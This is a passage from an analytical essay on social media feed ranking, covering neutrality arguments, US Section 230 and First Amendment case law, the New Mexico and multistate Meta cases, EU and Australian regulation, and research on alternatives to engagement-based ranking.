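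A defender who claims only local neutrality can reject much of this. Political neutrality is possible, and a company can cite it to rebut the accusation that staff rigged the results to help their side. Phillips-Brown accepts that this defence partly succeeds. The defender can also agree that neutrality has no value in itself and still treat it as an ideal. A referee's neutrality is valuable only for what it does for the game, but leagues are right to insist on it. A company whose search engine most voters use could influence an election, and a rule that keeps party politics out of its ranking limits that power even if it doesn't improve the results. "False ideal" is therefore too strong a term for local neutrality, although it fits global neutrality.

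Proof of good motives does not answer the P Party's complaint, because the party never claimed that anyone had plotted against it. Before the company measured how its weights affected small parties, it could say that it did not know. Once it has measured the effect and kept the weights, it is in the same position as the cafeteria manager who knows what each layout sells. It may have kept them only because they bring people back, but it then has to explain why that reason outweighs the harm to the P Party.

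Phillips-Brown says that Google would have to show why its weighting gives nobody a political advantage to dispel the suspicion of favouritism, but suspects that every weighting gives somebody one. A company could still rank the same pages under several reasonable weightings and publish how each party fared. A party that did badly under all of them would be in the Q Party's position, but the company would owe an explanation to a party that did badly only under the company's own weighting.

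## Neutrality as a defence in court and before regulators

In the United States, whether someone hurt by a feed can sue the company that runs it has depended since 2008 largely on whether judges consider the company's software a "neutral tool". That phrase does not appear in the statute they were interpreting.

### From message boards to neutral tools

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Traditionally, a newspaper that printed a reader's libellous letter was liable as if it had written it, while a bookshop was liable only if it had reason to know what it was selling. Two New York courts had applied these rules to early online services. CompuServe, which did not review what appeared on its forums, won in 1991. Prodigy, which removed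 offensive posts, lost in 1995 because its moderation made it resemble a newspaper. Companies were therefore safest if they left everything up. Congress wanted them to moderate, so it removed the liability that moderating had created, and it did not require them to be neutral in return.

Neutrality became relevant because a company has no protection for content it helped to create. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on Roommates.com, a website that required people to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children before looking for a room. The site lost immunity for the questionnaire because it had written the questions, which can break housing discrimination law. It kept immunity for a blank box in which users could write what they liked. The judges called tools like the box neutral because people could use them for lawful or unlawful purposes. A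 company loses protection only if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

Later judges extended this reasoning from text boxes to recommendations. *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) concerned a man who died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he had met on Experience Project, a site whose software analysed users' posts and suggested groups for them to join. The Ninth Circuit held that recommendations and notifications help people communicate and are not content themselves. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their families sued Facebook for connecting Hamas supporters. The Second Circuit majority found that Facebook's algorithms applied the same factors to any post, whether about football, Picasso or plumbers. Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part because he thought suggesting friends and groups went beyond publishing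 what other people had written.

The issue reached the Supreme Court in *Gonzalez v. Google*. The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015, argued that Google was responsible for YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos, even if it was not responsible for the videos. At the hearing in 2023, Justice Clarence Thomas asked how recommending those videos differed from recommending cooking videos to people interested in cooking, if the same algorithm did both. In its ruling, the Court did not decide what Section 230 covers.

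The defence is attractive, as Thomas's question shows, because a company that applies one rule to everyone has not singled out terrorists for help. But a rule can treat every post alike and still produce a lopsided feed, as in the earlier example where ranking by replies favoured angry posts.

### When curation is the company's own speech

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), technology companies challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The companies argued that they actively curated posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for further analysis, but its majority said that platforms make "expressive choices" when they apply their own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order. The First Amendment protects those choices much as it protects a newspaper editor's, even when an algorithm carries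 them out.

The majority did not settle whether free-speech protection covers a feed that only maximises engagement, as Justice Amy Coney Barrett pointed out in a separate opinion. The less a company's own judgement affects the order of posts, the harder it is to describe that order as the company's expression, so Facebook's claim in 2016 that it had no interest in "adding our point of view" would be awkward in a free-speech case.

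A few weeks later, another federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, relied on *Moody* to rule against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). TikTok's algorithm had recommended "Blackout Challenge" videos, in which people choke themselves, to a ten-year-old girl. She tried the challenge and died, and her mother sued. The judges reasoned that if recommendations are a platform's own speech under the First Amendment, they are also its own speech under Section 230, which shields platforms only from liability for information provided by others. TikTok could therefore face claims over its recommendations.

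In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, the law professor Goldman replies that selecting and promoting other people's content is what publishers do, and that it does not make the content their own. *Moody* did not discuss Section 230. A newspaper's letters page illustrates how the First Amendment and Section 230 could both apply. The choice of letters is the paper's expression, so the government cannot dictate it, but a reader still wrote each letter. Traditional law makes the paper liable for printing a libellous letter, and Section 230 removes that liability online. On this view, a company can invoke the First Amendment when the government tries to dictate what it publishes, and Section 230 when someone sues it for publishing other people's content.

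Goldman's reply is more convincing when the complaint is about what a post contains than when it is about a company sending the post to a particular person. A TikTok user made the choking video, but TikTok's recommender showed it to a ten-year-old. Goldman would answer that publishers have always decided what to promote and to whom, and warns that without protection for curation, Section 230 would cover little more than file-storage services such as Dropbox. Courts could try to avoid this by withdrawing protection only from personalised recommendations, but they would then have to decide how much personalisation a recommendation can involve before it loses protection.

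### The Rohingya case

In April 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied the neutral-tool defence in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*. The two plaintiffs are Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, and violence had driven them from their homes. They sought at least $150 billion on behalf of a wider group. They alleged that from 2009 Facebook's ranking promoted hateful posts because people reacted to them more, and that the resulting likes and comments encouraged the people who wrote those posts to write more of them.

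The judges illustrated the allegation with a user who posts a recipe for fish curry and then a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The story draws furious comments, so the software shows it to more people, who also comment, and the user stops posting recipes. This influence loop changes what people write as well as what they read. The judges had to assume the allegations were true to decide whether the case could continue, so nobody has tested them at trial.

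The judges held that Section 230 barred the claims. Under the court's earlier decisions, matching users with content is part of publishing, even if the users never asked for it. Calling Facebook a badly designed product did not change this, because the harm came through other people's posts. The judges contrasted the case with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim about a Snapchat feature that displayed how fast a user was travelling. That feature could encourage dangerous driving regardless of what other users posted.

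The judges also called Facebook's system of likes and comments neutral on its face. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from other posts, or that Meta had picked out violent users and urged them to write. But their theory required neither allegation. They believed the algorithm had spread hatred of the Rohingya because hateful posts drew reactions, even if it ranked posts without regard to subject. The court tested whether the algorithm treated posts differently based on their subject, but the plaintiffs' complaint was about the harm an algorithm can do even when it passes that test.

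All three judges thought their court had stretched Section 230 too far, but they had to follow its precedents. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would limit "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter something. Berzon compared a service that studies people's habits and recommends content to a matchmaker or direct marketer. She thought *Anderson* was right and that a recommendation carries a message from the company itself, whether or not the software personalises it.

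Judge Ryan Nelson, who also wrote the court's main opinion, agreed that recommendation algorithms should lose immunity when someone sues over the algorithm itself. He acknowledged that the First Amendment and Section 230 questions are distinct and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court has reconciled them. But he thought this was the wrong case for changing the law, because he understood Facebook's 2009 algorithm to be crude and untailored. Berzon disagreed because the complaint also described recommendations based on users' interests. Nelson would prefer a case about a personalised algorithm, or one in which a company promotes or demotes posts because of its own values.

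His second suggestion could bring back part of the problem Congress tried to solve in 1996. A company that demoted posts its staff considered hateful might be easier to sue over its ranking than one that ranked posts only by engagement, though a separate clause of Section 230 protects companies that restrict objectionable material in good faith.

The plaintiffs asked for a rehearing before 11 of the circuit's judges, according to MediaPost's *Court Urged To Reconsider Meta Liability Over Recommendations*. Meta opposed the request, arguing that the court's reading of Section 230 needs no revisiting, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. A rehearing might not save the case because, as Goldman points out, the trial court dismissed it on the grounds that the plaintiffs sued too late, and the appeals judges never said this was wrong.

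*Dyroff* was still binding in the Ninth Circuit in November 2026. In *Doe v. Facebook, Inc.*, an unpublished ruling of 3 November, three other judges held that *Moody* had not overruled *Dyroff*. They rejected a sex-trafficking victim's claim that Instagram's recommendations connected traffickers with vulnerable people. However, they let her pursue a claim that Instagram lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, because Meta could improve its reporting tool without having to monitor users' posts.

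### Features that Meta designed itself

Lawyers for children, schools and states have taken another approach, suggested by *Lemmon*, and sued over features rather than posts. In 2025 Nevada's highest court let a case against TikTok continue because it concerned a duty to provide a reasonably safe app, not a failure to remove videos. A Massachusetts trial judge had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 when refusing to dismiss the state's case over Instagram's design. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The verdict does not bind other courts, so it matters mainly as a sign of what jurors may accept.

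A New Mexico case, *State ex rel. Torrez v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), produced much fuller reasoning. The state accused Meta of misleading young people about the risks of its platforms and of creating a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole community. In March 2026, a jury found 75,000 violations of consumer law on the first claim and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court decided the nuisance claim himself on 6 August.

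Biedscheid borrowed an analogy from Meta's lawyers, who had compared the company to a factory accused of pollution. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its goods, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children are the pollution. A court can order a factory to clean up its emissions without closing it or choosing what it makes. The analogy works well for sexual exploitation, which nobody regards as a normal part of Instagram. It is harder to apply to a feed that holds teenagers' attention, because the ranking that delivers the posts also causes the harm.

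Much of the evidence about engagement came from inside Meta. A presentation from May 2020 linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions to less time spent. Witnesses described a report showing that by 2018 Meta knew that features such as autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications were "addictive-like". In 2022 staff reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. In 2023 they reported that engagement had an especially strong influence on the ranking of teenagers' feeds. Biedscheid concluded that Meta had designed these features to maximise engagement, that they harmed teenagers, and that Meta had acted knowingly.

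Arvind Narayanan, who reconstructed Facebook's 2018 formula, testified that Meta could choose other goals for its algorithms. For example, it could ask users more often what they value, or measure benefits over a longer period than its usual short experiments. His testimony undercuts the claim that ranking by engagement is simply how a feed works.

The evidence about the size of the harm is weaker. Zachary Ward, a health scientist, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Ward used the state's 2023 youth survey and medical research, and adjusted for other influences the survey recorded. This kind of analysis can miss influences the survey did not ask about, and it may get cause and effect backwards if unhappy teenagers turn to their phones. The figure covers all social media, so it does not measure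 how much Meta contributed, let alone autoplay or ranking. Meta's experts said scientific studies had not definitively shown that social media causes such harm. Biedscheid thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred to weigh the studies together with testimony from doctors and teachers.

### What the judge ordered and what he left alone

Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm over five years, in addition to the jury's $375 million. The fund allocates $420 million to treatment, $90 million to screening, $33 million to prevention, $15 million to referrals and $9 million to running the programme. The state had wanted a 15-year plan. Biedscheid shortened it because a plan that long would pay for harms beyond those that exist today, and reduced the amount further because other companies share the blame.

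He also ordered changes to how the platforms treat users under 18 in New Mexico. The table lists the changes most relevant to engagement and the features he did not change.

| Feature | Order for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Push notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, apart from exceptions such as messages from connected users |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
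| Time on Facebook and Instagram | No more than 90 hours a month in total |
| Recommending their accounts to adults they are not connected to | Banned |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

The time limit averages three hours a day, so it affects only heavy users. The top 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users were far above it, spending at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook alone.

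Biedscheid left autoplay, infinite scroll and ranking alone, even though he found that they help make the platforms hard for many teenagers to resist and that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops. One reason was that Meta's rivals use the same features but were not part of the case, so an order against only Meta could have damaged its business unreasonably. He thought legislators or government agencies should regulate features the whole industry uses. He also called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational" because they gave him nothing objective to measure.

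His remaining reason was that an order to change autoplay, infinite scroll and ranking might violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because these features directly affect how people see other users' posts. Notifications and like counts are further removed from the posts. For example, Meta can hide the number of likes on a photograph without changing the photograph or where it appears.

This is hard to reconcile with his ruling on liability, in which Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not protect Meta because the state was complaining about design rather than posts, and cited both *Lemmon* and *Anderson*. In deciding the remedy, he treated part of the same design as too closely tied to the posts for him to order changes to it. One defence of the distinction is that paying for harm leaves Meta free to arrange its feed, whereas an order would not. But Section 230 limits liability as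 well as orders, so if ranking counts as publishing, Meta also has an argument against paying for the effects of ranking. A higher court could still uphold much of the judgment based on the notifications, the like counts and Meta's failure to disclose risks.

Posts and design are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Biedscheid wrote that he was granting no relief over Meta's algorithms, yet he banned them from recommending children's accounts to unconnected adults. That ban is specific and easy to check, unlike a general instruction to put well-being ahead of engagement.

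### The case brought by the states

Thousands of other lawsuits about social media and young people were combined before one federal judge in California, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She examined the claims feature by feature and found that Section 230 barred those about features that involved Meta's role as a publisher, while the rest could continue. Meta tried to appeal before any trial. The Ninth Circuit dismissed that appeal on 10 August 2026 in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, because Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give a company a right to avoid being sued. This makes the defence less valuable in practice, since a company that loses an early argument over Section 230 may have to hand over internal documents and go through a trial before it can appeal.

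On 26 August, about a week after opening arguments in the trial of the states' claims, Meta settled with 47 states, agreeing to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen*, 2026). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) puts the maximum slightly lower, and *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports "sweeping changes" to both platforms. The $17 billion is about 18 times what the New Mexico court and jury imposed together. But a settlement creates no precedent, so it leaves open whether Section 230 protects an addictive feed.

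### Design as a risk in European law

Neutrality plays a smaller role in the EU's Digital Services Act. According to its preamble, a service can lose its exemption from liability for users' content if it stops handling that content neutrally and takes an active role that gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. Recommending posts automatically is not enough to show that the service knew about a particular illegal post.

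A separate part of the Act applies whether or not a company is neutral in this sense. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to children and to people's mental well-being, and how their recommender systems contribute. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. A company can't meet this duty by showing that its algorithm treats every post alike.

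In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Act, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations. In July it reached a preliminary finding against the design of Facebook and Instagram. The Commission was thus willing to challenge the kinds of features that the New Mexico judge left alone a few weeks later.

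The difference is partly institutional, because Biedscheid was hearing a case about one company and thought lawmakers should write the rules for a whole industry, and the EU's lawmakers had already written some. The Commission's findings are also less final than a judgment, because a company can inspect the evidence, reply to it and offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. That decision can carry a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

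### One feed under three legal tests

These rules rely on different ideas of neutrality. The judges in *Dyroff* and the Rohingya case considered a system neutral if it treats posts the same way whatever they are about. Those in *Anderson* considered it neutral only if the selection is not the company's own expression. The New Mexico judge and the European Commission considered whether a design is harmful. None of these ideas matches Phillips-Brown's definition, which excludes every value outside a system's aim. The table applies the legal tests to three imaginary feeds.

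| Feed | Indifferent to content? | Free of company authorship? | Free of harmful design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planning system that taught its user to like outrage | Yes | No | No, if the outrage harms her |
| A feed whose staff promote accurate health advice | No | No | Yes |
| A chronological feed with infinite scroll | Yes | Probably | No, if the scrolling harms people |

A company can fail a neutrality test and still win in court. Under the Ninth Circuit's precedents, the company that promotes health advice would probably keep its immunity, because choosing among users' posts is a normal part of publishing. Under *Moody*, it would also have a stronger free-speech claim than the company whose feed is optimised only for clicks.

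The outrage feed is the most revealing example. It passes the test of indifference because it applies one rule to calm and outrage alike, but it also changes the user, which the test was never designed to detect. A harm test could catch this, but somebody would have to prove that the change was bad for the user. The field experiments suggest this would be hard, and it would be harder than proving that a notification arrived at two in the morning.

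A company could avoid the dispute over authorship by switching everyone to a chronological feed, but that would not answer a regulator's objection to infinite scroll, because a chronological feed can also scroll endlessly.

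## Ranking by something other than engagement

A company that accepts its ranking will favour some values still has to decide which ones. A chronological feed is the simplest alternative to ranking by engagement, but it favours whoever posted most recently, and in Meta's 2020 experiment it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources. Most other proposals keep the ranking software and change its criteria.

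### Asking users and scoring quality

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) gives an unusually full account of what companies have tried. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues held a one-day workshop with 18 people, most of them from large platforms, then looked for public evidence on each point and found much of it in leaked Facebook documents. Some of the paper's conclusions rest only on what participants said about unpublished tests, and several of its authors worked for platforms.

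A company can combine engagement with other signals, such as quality scores and survey answers, when it ranks posts. A quality score is the same for every viewer and measures a property such as how informative a post is or whether it is clickbait. Paid raters assign some of these scores, and software trained on their ratings assigns others. In an item-level survey, the company asks a user about one post, for example "Is this post worth your time?" Few users see these questions, so the company trains a model to predict how each user would answer.

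Either signal can be added to the weighted sum as another term. In the earlier example with a comment weight of 15, post A scored 0.25 and post B scored 0.49. Suppose the model predicts a 0.6 chance that the user would call A worth her time and a 0.3 chance for B. If the survey term has a weight of 1, A scores 0.85 and B scores 0.79, so A moves to the top. With any weight below 0.8, B would still rank first.

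Quality scores appear to help retention (whether people keep coming back), but the benefit can take months to show, so a short test can lead to the wrong conclusion. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality scores from the formula that ranked the feeds of a random group of users. They were more active after a month but less active after two years.

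The evidence for surveys is thinner. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used them in ranking, and several said that at least one of their survey models predicted long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this. The models can also be poor at predicting survey answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained about 4% of the variation in answers. Even so, when Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% during a 15-day test.

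Ranking posts by users' survey answers still involves the designer's values, because the designer writes the question. People answer "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" differently. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

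### Approval from both sides

Bridging ranks an item higher if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. X uses it in Community Notes, where users write notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other users rate the notes. Suppose 800 left-wing and 200 right-wing users rate three notes. The table shows how many approve of each note and how it scores under three rules.

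| Note | Left approves | Right approves | All raters together | Average of the two groups | Lower of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a partisan jibe | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% | 10% |
| B, a dry clarification | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| C, a true correction that embarrasses the right | 95% | 30% | 82% | 62.5% | 30% |

A simple vote puts B last because the left has more raters. Averaging the two groups cancels that advantage and moves B above A. Only the strictest rule, which counts only the less enthusiastic group's ratings, puts B first, and this ranks it above a correction that is true. A designer who chooses bridging therefore still has to decide how much agreement to require.

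The designer also has to decide which disagreement matters. Twitter's system looked for the division that best separated the people rating a particular post, rather than asking for their party, and favoured notes with support on both sides of that division. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that such notes scored higher for helpfulness and were better at correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 similarly found that comments that drew engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side.

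Bridging favours posts that win approval from both sides of the main divide, so it protects people on either side better than people outside it. Where two large parties both dislike a small minority, a hostile post about that minority could win approval from both. A company operating there would need another safeguard, such as a quality score that counts attacks on any group.

### Five rankings over six months

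*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* is the largest independent test of alternatives like these. A browser extension changed participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Two rankings promoted posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third, the closest to the bridging in Community Notes, replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth showed posts that went against political stereotypes. The fifth added news from 95 outlets that experts considered credible.

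Together, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, partly because they felt less warmly towards their own party. All five estimates showed a reduction, but only those for the ranking that also demoted insults (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044) were statistically significant separately. Neither the ranking that promoted kind wording without demoting anything nor the one based on cross-party appeal had a significant effect.

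Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly those who were shown extra news or posts that broke stereotypes. The rankings that added these posts took them from accounts people did not follow, so they may have pushed out posts that people cared about. The extra news was meant to improve participants' knowledge of the news, but it had no measurable effect. Participants' well-being did not change either.

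These effects are small, but a platform might achieve larger ones. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it couldn't change what creators chose to post. But if a platform adopted one of these rankings, the drawbacks would also reach all its users.

### Letting people choose

A company could avoid choosing among these values by letting users choose, either with a switch between two feeds or with finer controls, like the 19 sliders in the study of feeds re-ranked by chosen values. Few people use such controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms at their workshop said only a few per cent of users adjusted their ranking in any way other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 put the share of users who opted out of the algorithmic feed at 1% to 10%. One platform increased the use of its controls as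 much as tenfold by making them easier to find or prompting people to use them.

An internal Meta document from 2021, made public in a court case, shows how much the default matters. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about a third of people would have accepted either setting, and nearly two-thirds wanted like counts enough to turn them back on. Inertia therefore explains only part of what people choose, at least for a feature they notice.

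Many people may also be content with the algorithm. In a 2025 survey across six countries, only a fifth of the more than 6,000 respondents said they would turn personalised recommendations off, given the chance, according to eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026). That is still at least twice the share who had done so on Twitter. The survey covered different people from the Twitter figure and asked about intentions, but the gap is what one would expect if some users dislike the algorithm and never change the setting.

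The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to switch off profiling, which means using data about a person to predict their interests. A feed without profiling can be chronological, but it can also list the most popular posts in the country. Сизов (2026), in *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж*, reports that regulators initially complained that platforms did not make opting out easy enough.

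Australia's government proposed a stronger version, "My Feed, My Way", in September 2026, and Parliament passed it on 25 November as part of the Digital Duty of Care Act. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose whether their default feed shows personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger children from social media.

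GeekRadar's *Australia's online safety vote puts the default social feed in users' hands* (2026) explains why the word "default" matters. An app could offer a tab for followed accounts and still open on recommendations at every visit, so the user would have to opt out each time. Under the new law, once someone chooses the following feed, the app should keep opening on it. The government has announced a 12-month transition, and the communications minister has yet to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work.

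Critics disagree about whether the law goes too far or not far enough. Most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which nobody gets algorithmic content without asking for it, according to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports that the Greens wanted this too. The US government objected to "rigid, one-size-fits-all platform design requirements", including forced chronological feeds, in a comment quoted by Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*. The law as passed does not force anyone to use a chronological feed. It relies on a pop-up box, which should reach people who would never open a settings menu. The minister has ruled out making the algorithm opt-in, according to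 Rintoul, in *Social media laws*, so people who dismiss the box will probably keep their recommendations.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

Designers sometimes leave the engagement ranking in place and add a feature meant to protect users from it. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an experiment in which this backfired. A Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For eight days in spring 2022, between 1 and 5 am, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users. The boost ended for each user once one reminder had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user receives in a day.

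The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group received a reminder, against 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 am than the second, and 2.18% more time overall. Most of the first group never got a reminder, so the effect on those who saw one because of the boost must have been much larger. The researchers estimate that these users' night-time use nearly doubled. Eight weeks after the campaign, the first group's night-time use was still 3.6% higher.

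Luo and colleagues think the reminders gave the recommender new evidence about users' tastes. It had been showing some users little celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it. When those users watched the reminders, the recommender received evidence that they did, and adjusted their feeds. In the following weeks, games' share of recommendations was about 3.9% larger than in the comparison group and anime's about 2.5% larger, while the shares of books and current affairs shrank. Users also watched a larger proportion of what the app recommended in almost every category, as one would expect if its predictions had improved.

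The random assignment is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but the reason for the increase is less certain. The researchers did not observe the recommender's estimates directly. They expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, and the measured changes fit this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. They also can't rule out that the celebrities made people like the app more in general, although time spent on its live streams did not change.

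If the explanation is right, the platform's mistake was to change one input to the score while still training the rest of the system to hold people's attention. The software counted a view of a video about going to bed like any other view. The platform could have tried keeping responses to the reminders out of the training data, and could have measured sleep or regret as well as use. Nobody asked the users how they felt, so the study can't establish whether the extra viewing reflected a better match to their tastes, worsened their sleep, or both.

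### Paternalism, menus and competition

Anyone who replaces engagement with something better for people can be accused of paternalism. The accusation is weakest against surveys, which use the person's own judgement, as long as the company did not choose the question to get a particular answer. It is stronger against quality scores, because a rater's opinion can outweigh that of a viewer who enjoys tabloid videos. Bridging is open to a different complaint, because it makes a feed serve other people as well as its reader, who may not have asked for that.

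One reply is that companies already impose on users in this way when they demote spam or threats, and few people object. A more modest reply is that a designer can make the new ranking the default and let people switch back. The default still isn't neutral, but anyone who prefers the old feed can restore it in a few seconds. This reply works only if the switch is easy to find and the user's setting is saved.

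Giving users control may only shift the designer's influence to deciding which options users get. Under Australia's law, for example, a user who chooses to see followed accounts decides whose posts appear but, as GeekRadar points out, not their order or what data the app collects. A company could sort those posts by predicted replies and still offer the choice as the government has described it. The options also do not include a feed based on surveys or bridging.

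That objection is correct, but the menu still has some value. Even with two options, a user can avoid the one she likes less, and the company learns something from her choice that it didn't learn from her clicks. People outside the company can also add options. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* used a browser extension to run five rankings on three platforms, and three of the rankings were chosen from outside entries to a competition. Participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop suggested that a chatbot could let people describe the feed they want in their own words, but doubted whether people who rarely tap a simple button would write whole sentences to it.

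Companies are more likely to object that a platform that gives up some engagement may lose users and advertising to a rival that does not. This objection is well founded for chronological feeds. Use fell in the Meta experiment, and people whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back.

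The long tests at YouTube and Facebook make the fear much less convincing for rankings that add quality signals. In the six-month trial, the alternative rankings cut active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking wasn't maximizing the time these users spent there. But the ranking based on cross-party appeal reduced time on X, so a company can't assume that every well-meant change will maintain or increase the time people spend on its platform.

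If a change is profitable, competition should eventually spread it. Changes that help users or the public but reduce time spent on the app, such as sending fewer prompts late at night, are harder to bring about. A company has good reason to hesitate to make such changes alone, which is an argument for rules that also bind its rivals. The New Mexico judge gave a similar reason for leaving autoplay to legislators.

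### What a company could publish

Users, researchers and regulators can judge the values in a ranking only if they know what the company was trying to achieve. Cunningham and colleagues observe that "platforms maximise engagement" can refer to goals at four levels. The table lists each one and what it would reveal.

| Level | Typical measures | What publishing it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Daily users, revenue, share of views that break the rules | The aim that the ranking serves |
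| Team goal over 6 to 12 months | Differences from users who did not get the new features | Whether the effects of changes last |
| Launch test of 1 to 2 weeks | Changes in clicks, views and quality | Why one design replaced another |
| Ranking score | Weights on predicted actions | What the software rewards in each post |

X has published its ranking weights, which belong to the last level. They are hard to interpret without knowing how rare each action is, and they do not show which tests X used to set them. A more useful disclosure would first state a checkable aim, such as "more people returning next month". It would then give each weight with the average size of the prediction it multiplies, to show how much each term contributes to a typical score.

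The company could add a list of its larger tests, including those that led to no change, with the length of each test and the measures it used to decide. For the autoplay countdown, it would report that the five-second version raised the share of viewers who watched another episode by 0.3 percentage points, and whether it asked viewers about it the next morning. It should keep reporting results for some time after each test ends, because most of the sleep reminders' effect on the feed appeared after the first week.

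Companies may object that publishing ranking weights helps spammers. The risk is real, since people already use reports and blocks to push down posts they dislike. But a spammer learns little from a ranking's average effect on sleep, regret or small political parties, so a company could publish those effects in full and the weights after a delay. Companies may also fear losing users, though the workshop found no strong evidence on how openness affects retention.

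Even researchers who work with a company may not get this information. The Chinese platform gave Luo and colleagues detailed records of what its users watched but did not tell them how much it had boosted the reminders. Australia's new law will require yearly written risk assessments that cover major design changes such as endless scrolling. If nobody but the regulator reads them, users offered a choice between two feeds will still have to choose without knowing how either is likely to affect them.
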